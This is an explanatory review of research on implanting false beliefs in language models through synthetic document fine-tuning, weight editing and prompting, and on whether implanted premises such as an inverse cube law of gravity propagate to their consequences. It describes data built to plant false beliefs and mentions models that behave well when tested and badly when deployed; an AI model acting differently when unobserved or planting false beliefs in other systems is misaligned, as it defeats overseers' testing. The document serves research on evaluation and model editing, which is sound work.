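# Whether a language model trained to believe a false premise also accepts what follows from it

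## The question and what is needed to follow it

Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. They pick up many facts this way, and researchers can later change some of what they learned. After further training on suitable text, a model that used to answer a question correctly will answer it falsely, and do so fairly consistently. Most people who came to accept a false claim would also accept at least the obvious things that follow from it. Experiments on whether language models do the same have so far given mixed results.

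Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance makes r² four times as large, so the force drops to one quarter. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on text in which Newton had discovered an inverse cube law instead, F = Gm₁m₂/r³. Under that law, doubling the distance would cut the force to one eighth. In this example, the premise (A), which researchers train the model to believe, is that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The consequence (B) is that doubling the distance cuts the force to one eighth. Both claims are false, and a competent model rejects them before training. If the training text asserts A many times and never mentions B, does the model end up accepting B as well?

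Other cases need a background fact. Suppose that training convinces a model that the singer Ed Sheeran won the gold medal in the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics (A). Noah Lyles actually won it, as Bowman reported in *In a photo finish, American Noah Lyles wins 100-meter final* (2024). Someone can infer from A that Lyles did not win (B) only if they know that the race had a single winner and that Sheeran and Lyles are different people. Such knowledge is the link between A and B. In the gravity case, the link is the meaning of "inverse cube" plus some school arithmetic. The model must already know the link, because otherwise its failure to accept B would show only that it lacked this knowledge.

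Implanting A means changing a model so that it treats A as true. Propagation means a change in the model's acceptance of B caused by implanting A.

People have several reasons to care about propagation. One is that facts go out of date. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists changing information and individual factual mistakes among the things that developers want to fix without training a new model. If a model learns the name of a new prime minister but still describes the old one as head of the government, the correction is incomplete. Another reason is safety testing. A model that can tell evaluation from deployment may behave well in the first and badly in the second. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a remedy, which is to make the model believe something false during the test,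 for example that it isn't being tested. This only works if the model also acts on what follows from the false belief. Partly adopted facts may also carry a risk of their own. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on false versions of 12 facts and found that the more strongly it still represented the true version afterwards, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, though this is only a correlation across a small number of facts. Finally, studying propagation could help show whether a model learns its training text as sentences to reproduce or as a picture of the world they describe.

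### Weights, training, prompts and activations

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The model in which Slocum and colleagues implanted the cube law has about 70 billion weights. What a model can recall without looking it up depends on its weights, but they are not a list of statements that a person could read and correct.

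Developers set the weights by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, separates training into two stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever it makes mistakes. A language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on additional text, usually far less of it, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) notes that the boundary between the stages is partly a convention, because many models go through more than two rounds of training. Implanting a false premise is near that boundary. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the method used in the gravity example, researchers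 continue training a finished chat model on articles and textbook passages written by another model, using the same kind of next-word prediction as in pretraining.

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to respond to. As the model processes the prompt, each layer computes a long series of numbers from the output of the layer before, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. The intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations. Changing the prompt changes the activations but not the weights, which stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Researchers can record activations and look in them for signs of what the model is representing at that moment.

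One can also put a false premise in the prompt, without any training, but the model may then go along with the premise without believing it. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in a small open model's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the model sometimes used the fact, but when it did, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. A model can report what its instructions claim in this way without accepting the claim as true. The harder and more interesting case is a premise that has been trained into the weights and appears nowhere in the conversation.

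### What it means for a model to believe something

Researchers in this area mostly use "believes" in a deliberately modest sense. When Sutradhar and Roger say a model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does. The model should answer in line with the claim across many wordings and tasks, including tasks that never mention the claim. Slocum and colleagues ask for more. To assess what they call "belief depth", they look at whether the model uses an implanted fact in related contexts, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for things it learned in the ordinary way. Propagation from A to B is an example of the first criterion.

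The two usages correspond roughly to an older division in philosophy. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have suitable tendencies to act and think in certain ways across actual and possible circumstances, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents the world as a certain way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws the same contrast and adds that no theory of belief is generally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents remains controversial. Part of the worry is that storing information is not enough for belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people can learn about the world from a model simply because it contains the relevant information. The same is true of an encyclopedia, which nobody thinks has beliefs.

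*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting a state inside the network as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence matters most here. An internal state that combines the cube law, the arithmetic and the answer "one quarter" is not coherent, and to that extent it is a poorer candidate for a belief. But coherence comes in degrees on this account, so one missed consequence would not settle whether the state is a belief. The paper also acknowledges that many accounts of belief do not appeal to internal representations.

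Relying on behaviour alone has practical problems. Training can teach a model to assert a claim, but the assertion by itself does not prove that the model treats the claim as true more widely. After Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong answers, it wrote wrong answers when it replied freely but still assigned more probability to the right answer when it had to choose between options. A model's behaviour can also be inconsistent. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could correctly identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. "The model believes A" is therefore a summary of many observations, and a test of B should start from a model that accepts A when asked in more than one way.

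### Strict and probable consequences

The gravity and Olympics examples both involve strict consequences, meaning that B must be true if A and the link are true. If the link is false, A no longer guarantees B. For example, if the officials in Paris had declared a dead heat and awarded two gold medals, Sheeran's victory would not rule out Lyles's.

A probable consequence is one that A makes more likely without guaranteeing it. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), then asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner, so a model that accepts the claim should tend to give a higher figure, though it need not, because bakeries in such a world might buy sturdier ovens. The same premise can have consequences of both kinds. The inverse cube law strictly implies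 the figure of one eighth, but it may or may not change the length of the Earth's year, since, as Slocum and colleagues note, the imagined world might contain some mechanism that keeps the year the same.

The difference affects how much one can conclude from a model's answers. A model that asserts the cube law and then answers "one quarter" has contradicted itself, provided that it understands the question and can do the arithmetic. A model that accepts the hotter ovens but leaves the maintenance budget unchanged may have made no mistake, so someone has to judge whether its reasoning reflects the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues used a second language model to make that judgment and set aside answers that fitted either version of the facts. Probable consequences still matter, because most of what people do with their knowledge involves them. A model that got every strict consequence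 right but ignored the probable ones would not be using the claim the way people normally use their beliefs.

### Two ways to arrive at B

Suppose that a model does answer "one eighth" after training. There are two quite different ways in which this could have come about.

Training on A may have changed the model's stored view of B, so that the weights that used to produce "one quarter" now produce "one eighth" directly, without using the cube law. Alternatively, the stored view of B may be unchanged, and the model works B out from A when asked, by recalling the cube law and doing the arithmetic to get one eighth. Many current models can do this in writing, by producing intermediate steps before they answer (chain of thought). A model may also do it within its activations, without writing out the steps, although language models are known to be weak at combining two separately stored facts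 in this way.

A user might ask whether Noah Lyles won the 100 metres in Paris. The question does not mention Ed Sheeran, and the model's training strongly favours the old answer, yes. To answer no, the model has to recall the implanted claim about the race without the cue of Sheeran's name, detect that it conflicts with the old answer, and answer according to the implanted claim. If any of these steps fails, the model will tell one user that Sheeran won and another that Lyles did. The gravity example poses a similar problem, because "one quarter" is a standard answer in physics teaching. A model that answers in a single word may give that answer, but the same model has a good chance of arriving at one eighth if it first writes down the formula with r³.

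On a dispositional view of belief, both routes might count as accepting B if they produce the same answers, but in practice they often won't. A model works out B only when something in the situation prompts the reasoning, and much of what a model does, such as writing code or planning a task, never raises the question of B explicitly. A changed stored view would be available in those cases too. For the same reason, a test that allows written reasoning may measure something different from a test that demands an immediate answer.

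### Why the answer is not obvious

One might think that B comes for free, since it follows from A. But what follows from A is a fact about the claims, and training operates on weights. In next-word training the algorithm reduces a quantity called the loss. For a text made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T it is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The loss is high when the model finds the actual text surprising. Imagine the sentence "Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance". If the model gives "cube" a probability of 0.01 at the relevant point, that word contributes about 4.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the contribution is about 0.1. The words "one eighth" appear nowhere in this calculation. Two sets of weights that predict the training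 text equally well have the same loss, even if one of them yields "one eighth" and the other "one quarter", so the loss gives no reason to prefer the coherent one.

Whether B changes is therefore a question about generalisation, or how the effects of training spread to cases outside the training text. One reason to expect some spread is that the same weights contribute to many different answers, so it is hard to change one answer without affecting others. Another is that when the training text covers a premise from many angles, one broad change in how the model represents gravity may predict all of the text more simply than many small, separate changes.

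Hase and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a model trained to believe a false premise will also accept what follows from it. They describe editing a model as, in practice, changing its output for a particular prompt from an old answer to a new one, and they ask why a small amount of fine-tuning should set off any process of belief revision that the model has learned. A model may well have learned how a sensible person would revise their views on hearing that gravity obeys a cube law, and may be able to write a good essay about it. It can use what it has learned when it answers a prompt, but fine-tuning is a separate procedure that adjusts the weights from outside, and ordinary fine-tuning includes no step for working out what else would have to change.

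## What a coherent believer would do on coming to accept A

To say that a model has missed a consequence of A, we need a standard for what it should have concluded. Probability theory and the logic of belief revision each offer one. Probability theory limits how confident a believer can be in several claims at the same time. The logic of belief revision describes how to get from an old set of beliefs to a new one when some beliefs must be given up. Both leave the believer more freedom than "B follows from A" suggests.

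### How confident in B one has to be

Let P(A) be the probability that a believer gives to A, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If A entails B, so that B is true in every situation where A is true, then

P(B) ≥ P(A).

B is true whenever A is, and may be true even when A is false, so B must be at least as probable as A. Someone who is 95% confident in the inverse cube law must be at least 95% confident that doubling the distance cuts the force to one eighth.

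Often A leads to B only with the help of a link, and the believer may have doubts about the link as well. The rule is then

P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(if A then B) − 1.

A and the link together entail B, so B must be at least as probable as A and the link both being true. The probabilities of A and the link set a minimum for that joint probability. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* points out that it would be incoherent to give two claims a probability of 0.6 each but only 0.1 to both being true. The probability of both must be at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

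Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, work through a case where A has a probability of 0.9 and the link from A to B has a probability of 0.8, so B must have at least 0.7. The rule is that the doubt about B, or one minus its probability, may not exceed the sum of the doubts about A and the link, which here are 0.1 and 0.2. Once those two doubts add up to 1 or more, B can have any probability. A model that gives A only 0.4 and the link 0.6 could therefore reject B outright without breaking the rule, which is one reason to check that a model firmly accepts A before testing it on B.

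The same holds for longer arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general result, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes proved in 1966: the doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. Suppose that B follows from A through five links, and that a believer gives A and each link a probability of 0.95. The doubt about each of these six premises is 0.05, which adds up to 0.30, so the believer must give B a probability of at least 0.70. With 19 links instead of five, the minimum drops to zero. This is the worst case, but it can occur, so a believer can coherently be confident of every step in a long argument and still doubt its conclusion.

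For probable consequences there is no entailment to rely on, and the general rule is

P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) + P(B|not A)(1 − P(A)).

P(B|A), the probability of B given A, is how confident the believer is in B supposing A is true. The rule takes a weighted average of two cases, one where A is true and one where it is false. In the bakery example, suppose a model gives a large maintenance budget a probability of 0.7 if bakers use 450°F and 0.4 if they don't. If training raises P(A) from 0.01 to 0.95 and doesn't change those two figures, P(B) should rise from about 0.40 to about 0.69, not to 0.95. If the first figure were 0.45 instead of 0.7, a coherent model would hardly change its answer. To know how large a shift to expect, one has to measure both conditional probabilities in the model itself.

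Sometimes the believer has no opinion about one of the two cases. Evans and colleagues imagine a Dr Adler, who has an even chance of submitting her paper to a journal with a 0.8 probability of accepting it. Otherwise, she will send it to a journal she knows nothing about. The coherent probabilities that her paper is accepted then range from 0.4 (if the unknown journal is certain to reject it) to 0.9 (if it is certain to accept it).

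### Rejecting A or giving up the link

These rules apply to beliefs that someone holds at the same moment. They rule out some combinations, but they don't determine which belief should change. Rearranging the second rule makes this clear:

P(A) ≤ P(B) + 1 − P(if A then B).

A believer who gives B a probability of 0.02 and the link 0.99 cannot coherently give A more than 0.03. Becoming more confident in B would allow a higher probability for A. But the believer could also keep the old view of B and reject A, or decide that the link is less certain than it seemed.

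The inverse cube law is a good illustration because it implies that planets' orbits are unstable, which conflicts with what everyone can observe. A planet of mass m stays on a circular orbit of radius r only if gravity pulls it inwards with a force of L²/(mr³), where L is its angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the radius). L stays constant if the planet drifts inwards, so the required pull grows as 1/r³. Under Newton's actual law, gravity grows only as 1/r², so it soon becomes too weak to hold the planet at the smaller distance, and the planet swings back out. Under a cube law, the required pull and the actual pull both grow as 1/r³. If they match at one distance, they match at every distance, and nothing corrects a drift once it has begun.

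Physicists know this result from work on why space has three dimensions, since gravity would follow an inverse cube law in a space with four. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021) says that a planet there whose orbit was slightly off circular would spiral into its star or away into empty space. According to *On the dimensionality of spacetime*, which credits the point to Paul Ehrenfest in 1917, two bodies under such a law have no stable orbits. *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019) gives a general condition for stable orbits, which implies that the power of the distance in the force law must be below three, so an inverse cube law just fails to meet it.

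If A is the cube law and the link is the rest of mechanics, the consequence B is that the planets have no stable orbits. But the Earth has been orbiting the Sun for billions of years, so a believer who accepts the cube law cannot coherently keep all their other beliefs. They could accept B and conclude that the evidence for the Earth's long history is mistaken. They could keep the history and look for a flaw in the link, perhaps an unknown force that stabilizes the orbits or a different law of motion. Or they could decide that the cube law is false after all, as a physicist who read the claim in a magazine would.

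All of these responses can be coherent, so a test that accepts only "planetary orbits are unstable" would mark some coherent models as wrong. Researchers can reduce the problem by settling the matter in the universe context, the description of the imagined world from which they generate the training text. They can also test a consequence that follows by arithmetic alone, as one eighth follows from the cube law. No sensible believer would give up arithmetic to accommodate a claim about gravity, so a model that keeps "one quarter" can stay coherent only by rejecting the cube law.

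### Minimal change

The best-known theory of which beliefs to give up is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. Expansion adds a sentence along with its consequences. Contraction removes a sentence, and with it enough of the others that it no longer follows from what remains. Revision, the operation that matters here, adds a sentence p while keeping the set consistent. It combines the other two:

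K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept p, a coherent believer first removes "not p" from their beliefs and then adds p. They should give up as few beliefs as possible in the process, a principle called minimal change.

In the Olympic example, K contains the sentences that Noah Lyles won the race, that the race had one winner, and that Lyles and Ed Sheeran are different people. Together they imply that Sheeran did not win. Before adding "Sheeran won", the believer has to remove "Sheeran did not win", which requires giving up at least one of the three. Giving up any one of them is enough, so the believer can't choose by counting how many sentences each option removes. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their "epistemic entrenchment", which is roughly how useful they are for explaining and predicting other things. Natural laws and general rules rank above single facts, so the believer keeps the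 rule that a race has one winner and gives up Lyles's victory. Adding "Sheeran won" then also adds "Lyles did not win", because the set contains all its own consequences.

In the gravity example, entrenchment counts against accepting A itself, because the cube law contradicts a natural law, and natural laws are likely to be among a model's most entrenched beliefs. The AGM theory nevertheless requires the believer to accept any new claim. This requirement, called Success, is the most controversial of the theory's basic postulates for revision, and later theories relax it. In semi-revision, for instance, the believer accepts a new claim only if it has more epistemic value than the old beliefs that contradict it. By that standard, a model that still rejects the cube law after training may be right to do so, though it then can't be used to find out whether B follows.

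Two believers can also agree about everything and still differ after they learn the same thing. In the encyclopedia article's example, Abe and Bob both believe that a political party will support a steel subsidy. Abe separately believes that Ms Smith, one of the party's members of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both therefore expect her to vote in favour. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob does not, and neither has made a mistake. By analogy, two models could give identical answers before training and coherently give different answers afterwards, depending on how each had come to hold its view of B. However, Abe can coherently keep his belief about Smith only because he can give up the connection between her vote and the party's position, which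 he couldn't do if the connection were arithmetic.

### Whether there is a single correct update

Hase and colleagues apply these difficulties to language models. They list 12 open problems with model editing, several of which are reasons to doubt that each new fact has one correct set of effects.

One problem is that the right conclusion depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle in which a green apple counts as evidence that all ravens are black, since the apple is a non-black thing that isn't a raven. Seeing the apple proves the claim if it was the last unseen object in the world and every raven so far was black, but it is almost no evidence if billions of objects remain unseen. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple and both be rational. Judging a model's conclusions would require knowing its background beliefs,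 and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had taken them into account.

Another difficulty is that a new fact may fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Nobody can say what probability a model should then give to Obama's being American. More ordinary edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places, and there would be little reason to prefer one of them.

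When the premise is more extreme, people can't even list the possibilities. If the moon is made of cheese, either the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and someone lied about it, or something stranger happened. Hase and colleagues point out that such edits to core beliefs are the most demanding test of an editing method, and that evaluators have no correct answers to check the results against. Editing usually makes this harder by giving the model only a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or supporting evidence. A person who read that sentence would want to know who wrote it and whether someone had moved the tower.

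Even modest consequences are hard to grade when they are only probable. If biologists report that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, most people won't know how likely it is to be venomous. Experts may reasonably disagree, and averaging their answers can produce a number that none of them would defend.

These objections matter more for probable consequences than for strict ones. It is hard to say how much a model's estimate of a bakery budget should change, but we can still calculate what a cube law does to the force at twice the distance. Even in the Obama case, the two men must come from the same country, whichever it is, so a model that called one American and the other Canadian would have failed to incorporate the edit.

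### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

Because there was no answer key, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate one. They took facts about people and things from Wikidata, an online database, and made some properties depend on others. For example, where someone studied affected their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts, with some deliberate inconsistencies, and trained a model with 83 million weights on it from scratch.

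They fitted a second, purely statistical model to the same text. This Bayesian reasoner counts how often each claim appears and turns the counts into probabilities. To calculate the probability that someone has a given occupation, it takes the probability of that occupation for each place the person might have studied, and averages these, weighted by the probability that the person studied there. This is the general rule for P(B) given earlier, with many alternatives instead of only A and not A. When the researchers changed a fact, they gave the reasoner the new sentence as strong additional evidence and recalculated everything that depended on that fact.

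They then fine-tuned the language model on the changed sentence and compared it with the reasoner on 5,000 test cases. In one case, the edit changed the writer Grace Stone Coates's place of study to San Salvador University. The reasoner's best guess for her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but did not change her occupation to match.

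This was typical of edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question. After these edits, the language model's answer about the edited fact always matched the reasoner's, but its answer about the dependent fact matched only 1% of the time, down from 97% before the edit. The average gap between its probabilities and the reasoner's, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.34 to 0.59. Answers about other people barely changed, so the edits had not simply damaged the model.

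The figures are weaker evidence about today's large models than they look. The training text stated people's occupations directly, so a model could score 97% by memorising them without learning that education predicts occupation. If it had not learned that link, its failure to change the occupation is weak evidence about propagation. The same doubt applies to the finding that, after the model learned that Coates had studied at San Salvador University, it did not come to accept the sentence stating that this claim "is true". That sentence follows strictly from the claim in a single step, but the model seems never to have learned what words like "true" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better and that other choices of Bayesian reasoner are possible.

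More recent work suggests that training can bring a model closer to the Bayesian standard, at least on a narrow task. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer from earlier choices. A model fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for one fine-tuned on the user's actual choices. Before fine-tuning, agreement was close to the one in three expected from guessing. Because the evidence was in the prompt, the result shows that models can learn to update on what they are reading, but not that they revise other beliefs when someone changes a fact in their weights.

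### Whether models owe any coherence when people lack it

One might object that it is unfair to expect a model that accepts A to accept B as well, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. A person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing every theorem about prime numbers.

Belief revision theorists concede that a belief set containing all its own consequences is an idealisation. The philosopher Isaac Levi reads such a set as what someone is committed to believing, which is usually more than they actually believe. On this reading, a person who misses a consequence has fallen short of their own commitments, and the standard still applies to them. But this does not establish how far people normally fall short, which we can learn only by observing what they do.

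According to *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning*, practically everyone accepts the simplest inference, from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". People less reliably infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". Evans and colleagues note that people sometimes resist even the simplest inference, typically when they doubt that A leads to B. For example, many people who are told that the environment will be safer if Britain builds more nuclear power plants, and that Britain will build them, refuse to conclude that the environment will be safer. That is reasonable if they don't believe that more plants would make it safer.

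Evans and colleagues also asked people to assign probabilities to the premises and conclusions of such arguments. The answers were coherent more often than chance would predict, and much more often when the statements appeared together as an argument than when people judged them in separate tasks. This gives the objection some force, because a model asked about B with no mention of A is in much the same position as the people who judged the statements separately.

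The further B is from A, the more allowance we should make for a believer who accepts A but not B. "Lyles did not win" is one step from "Sheeran won", and everyone who follows athletics knows the link. A person who sincerely accepted that Sheeran won but kept saying that Lyles did would puzzle their friends, who might doubt that the person had understood the claim. By contrast, deriving the instability of planetary orbits from the cube law takes the laws of motion, the conservation of angular momentum and some algebra, and plenty of people could accept the law for years without noticing that it makes orbits unstable. Hase and colleagues make the related point that a sensible agent stops working out consequences at some stage and gets on with its other goals. Doubts can also add up over a long derivation, so a believer who follows one to the end may still be entitled to reject the conclusion.

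Which derivations count as long may differ between models and people. One can check this for a given model by stating A in the prompt and seeing whether it gives B at once. If it does, the step from A to B is easy for that model, and difficulty is a poor explanation for missing the same step after training.

Some would go further and deny that a language model is obliged to be coherent at all. Hase and colleagues consider the view that models are more like databases, which store what people put into them and don't aim to be consistent. If a database lists two winners of the same race, the fault lies with whoever maintains it. They think this view fits less well once developers have trained a model to give truthful and consistent answers, though nobody knows how far that training changes what the model is doing. The probability rules are still useful for detecting inconsistent answers, whether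 or not the model can be blamed for them.

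## How the false premise is trained in

Researchers have to get a model to accept A before they can test it on B. They usually do this with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is further training on machine-written documents written as if A were true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, describe the current form of the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They took most of the procedure from earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, Samuel Marks and others, and added a step in which a model revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues built on this version for their experiments with the cube law and the hotter ovens.

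### From a description of a world to a trained model

The procedure starts with a universe context, which is a description of the imagined world several paragraphs long. One of Slocum and colleagues' contexts supports the claim that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In this imagined world, an economist discovered the effect in 2018, an analysis of 14 million trades confirmed it, and a brain-scanning study explained it. Universe contexts thus supply the source and evidence that Hase and colleagues complained were missing from ordinary editing, which gives a model only a bare sentence.

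A language model then turns the context into training text in several stages. In Wang and colleagues' version, the model first condenses the context into a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It expands each type into ideas for particular documents, so "magazine article" might become a profile of Newton that describes how he found the cube law. It writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the context.

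The revision step at first seemed to make a very large difference, but in June 2025 Wang and colleagues reported a mistake in their code. The model that wrote the first drafts had not seen the universe context, so its drafts sometimes contradicted it, and revision was fixing those contradictions. After they corrected the code, revision helped only modestly.

Training on these documents alone makes a model bring up A where it doesn't belong. After learning a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might work the drug into its advice on writing a novel. Slocum and colleagues take two precautions against this. They mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, and they put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. They also mask the tag, which means leaving it out of the loss. For a document x₁, …, x_T that follows the tag d, the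 loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | d, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The model learns what kind of text follows the tag, but it isn't trained to produce the tag itself. It can therefore learn what the documents claim without learning to start such documents unprompted.

For each premise, Slocum and colleagues normally train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, or 20 million in total. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, costs about $80 per premise.

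The training leaves the model's original weights as they are and learns an addition to them, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns, the adapter replaces it with

W′ = W + UV,

where U has m rows and r columns, and V has r rows and n columns. Training adjusts only U and V. A matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers, but with r = 64 the two thin matrices hold about one million between them. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change to W can be. Slocum and colleagues use a rank of 64. They found that even a rank of 1 could implant beliefs reliably, though it took ten passes through the documents instead of one. Making a model assert something false thus doesn't require an elaborate change to its weights.

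### Other ways of putting A into a model

The closest alternative to SDF is the same kind of training on plainer text. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrases of the universe context answered direct questions about A about as well as models trained on varied documents, but used A less when answering questions about its consequences. Wang and colleagues compared a million tokens of paraphrases with a million tokens of documents. They found little difference on their hardest test, in which a model sees the true and false accounts side by side and has to say which is more likely. Restating A many times therefore does much to make a model assert it. Hase and colleagues used even plainer text, fine-tuning their small model on the changed sentence alone. All these methods change the weights through next-word prediction and differ only in the training text.

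Direct weight editing needs no training documents. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a method that replaces one association at a time, for example changing the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. AlphaEdit first searches for a layer that holds the existing fact, then treats a weight matrix W in that layer as a lookup table. The activations for the subject (here, the baking temperature) serve as a key k, and the activations for the new answer serve as a value v. The method looks for a change D to the matrix such that, roughly,

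(W + D)k = v and DK₀ = 0,

where K₀ holds activations from 20,000 passages of Wikipedia. The first condition installs the new answer. The second keeps the layer's output for the Wikipedia passages the same, so that the edit does not disturb other knowledge.

A universe context does not fit this format, so Slocum and colleagues split it into single-sentence claims. One context describes a vote on a constitutional amendment in Kansas. The claim "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit, but it doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing words mixes them into the activations that serve as the key. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, often implanting one part of a story without the rest. Giving it more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. AlphaEdit was designed for single associations, so it may well do better on an isolated fact.

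Putting the false premise in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts for each false claim, making each as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. The prompted models used the claim in many tasks but abandoned it far more readily than SDF models when told to examine their beliefs. Wang and colleagues found that putting the universe context in the system prompt worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims but much worse for highly implausible ones. A likely reason is that the weights still encode the true version, which the model can use whenever the prompt seems unreliable.

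### What decides whether A takes hold

Slocum and colleagues sorted their false claims into four classes by plausibility. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training text ends.

| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
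| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

SDF worked for most claims in the first three classes and was least reliable for the egregious ones. Claims about events after the cutoff are easy to implant but are weak premises for testing propagation. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events for this class, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the model often treated the false versions as likely even before SDF.

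The researchers assigned the classes by judgement, but a measurement taken before SDF can also predict whether the model will come to believe a claim. Slocum and colleagues gave Llama questions with one true and one false option and recorded the log probability it assigned to the false one. They averaged this over the questions about each claim and fitted an S-shaped curve relating the average to the model's belief after SDF. The fit had an r² near 0.6 on most of their tests, so the average accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief between claims. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well. These figures are rough because they come from only 24 claims and one model, and other influences could explain the remaining 40% of the variation.

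Belief depends partly on the amount of training text. It usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. At 10,000 documents, models already agreed with most of the subtle claims and the claims about earlier events when asked directly, while belief in the egregious claims kept growing with more documents. Variety also matters more for egregious claims. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly mark code with an "ignore below" comment and that reviewers skip whatever follows it. When Slocum and colleagues kept the length of training fixed but used 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once, the belief rate for this claim fell from 80% to 50%. Repeating documents did not reduce belief in the more plausible claims.

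The documents also have to agree with one another. Slocum and colleagues started with a deliberately flawed set that contradicted the universe context in places, supported A only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude correct one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the context or more direct about A strengthened belief substantially, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

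An ideal Bayesian reasoner would also need more evidence for a less plausible claim, but it would consider where the evidence came from. Models trained with SDF show little sign of doing this. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular made no clear difference. When asked, Llama judged many of the documents to be obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' description of SDF before applying SDF to it, and SDF worked just as well.

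### When the documents say that A is false

Slocum and colleagues opened every synthetic document with a warning that it was meant to make language models believe something false. A second version also listed which details were untrue. Both versions weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When shown such a document and asked whether to trust it, the model easily identified it as false.

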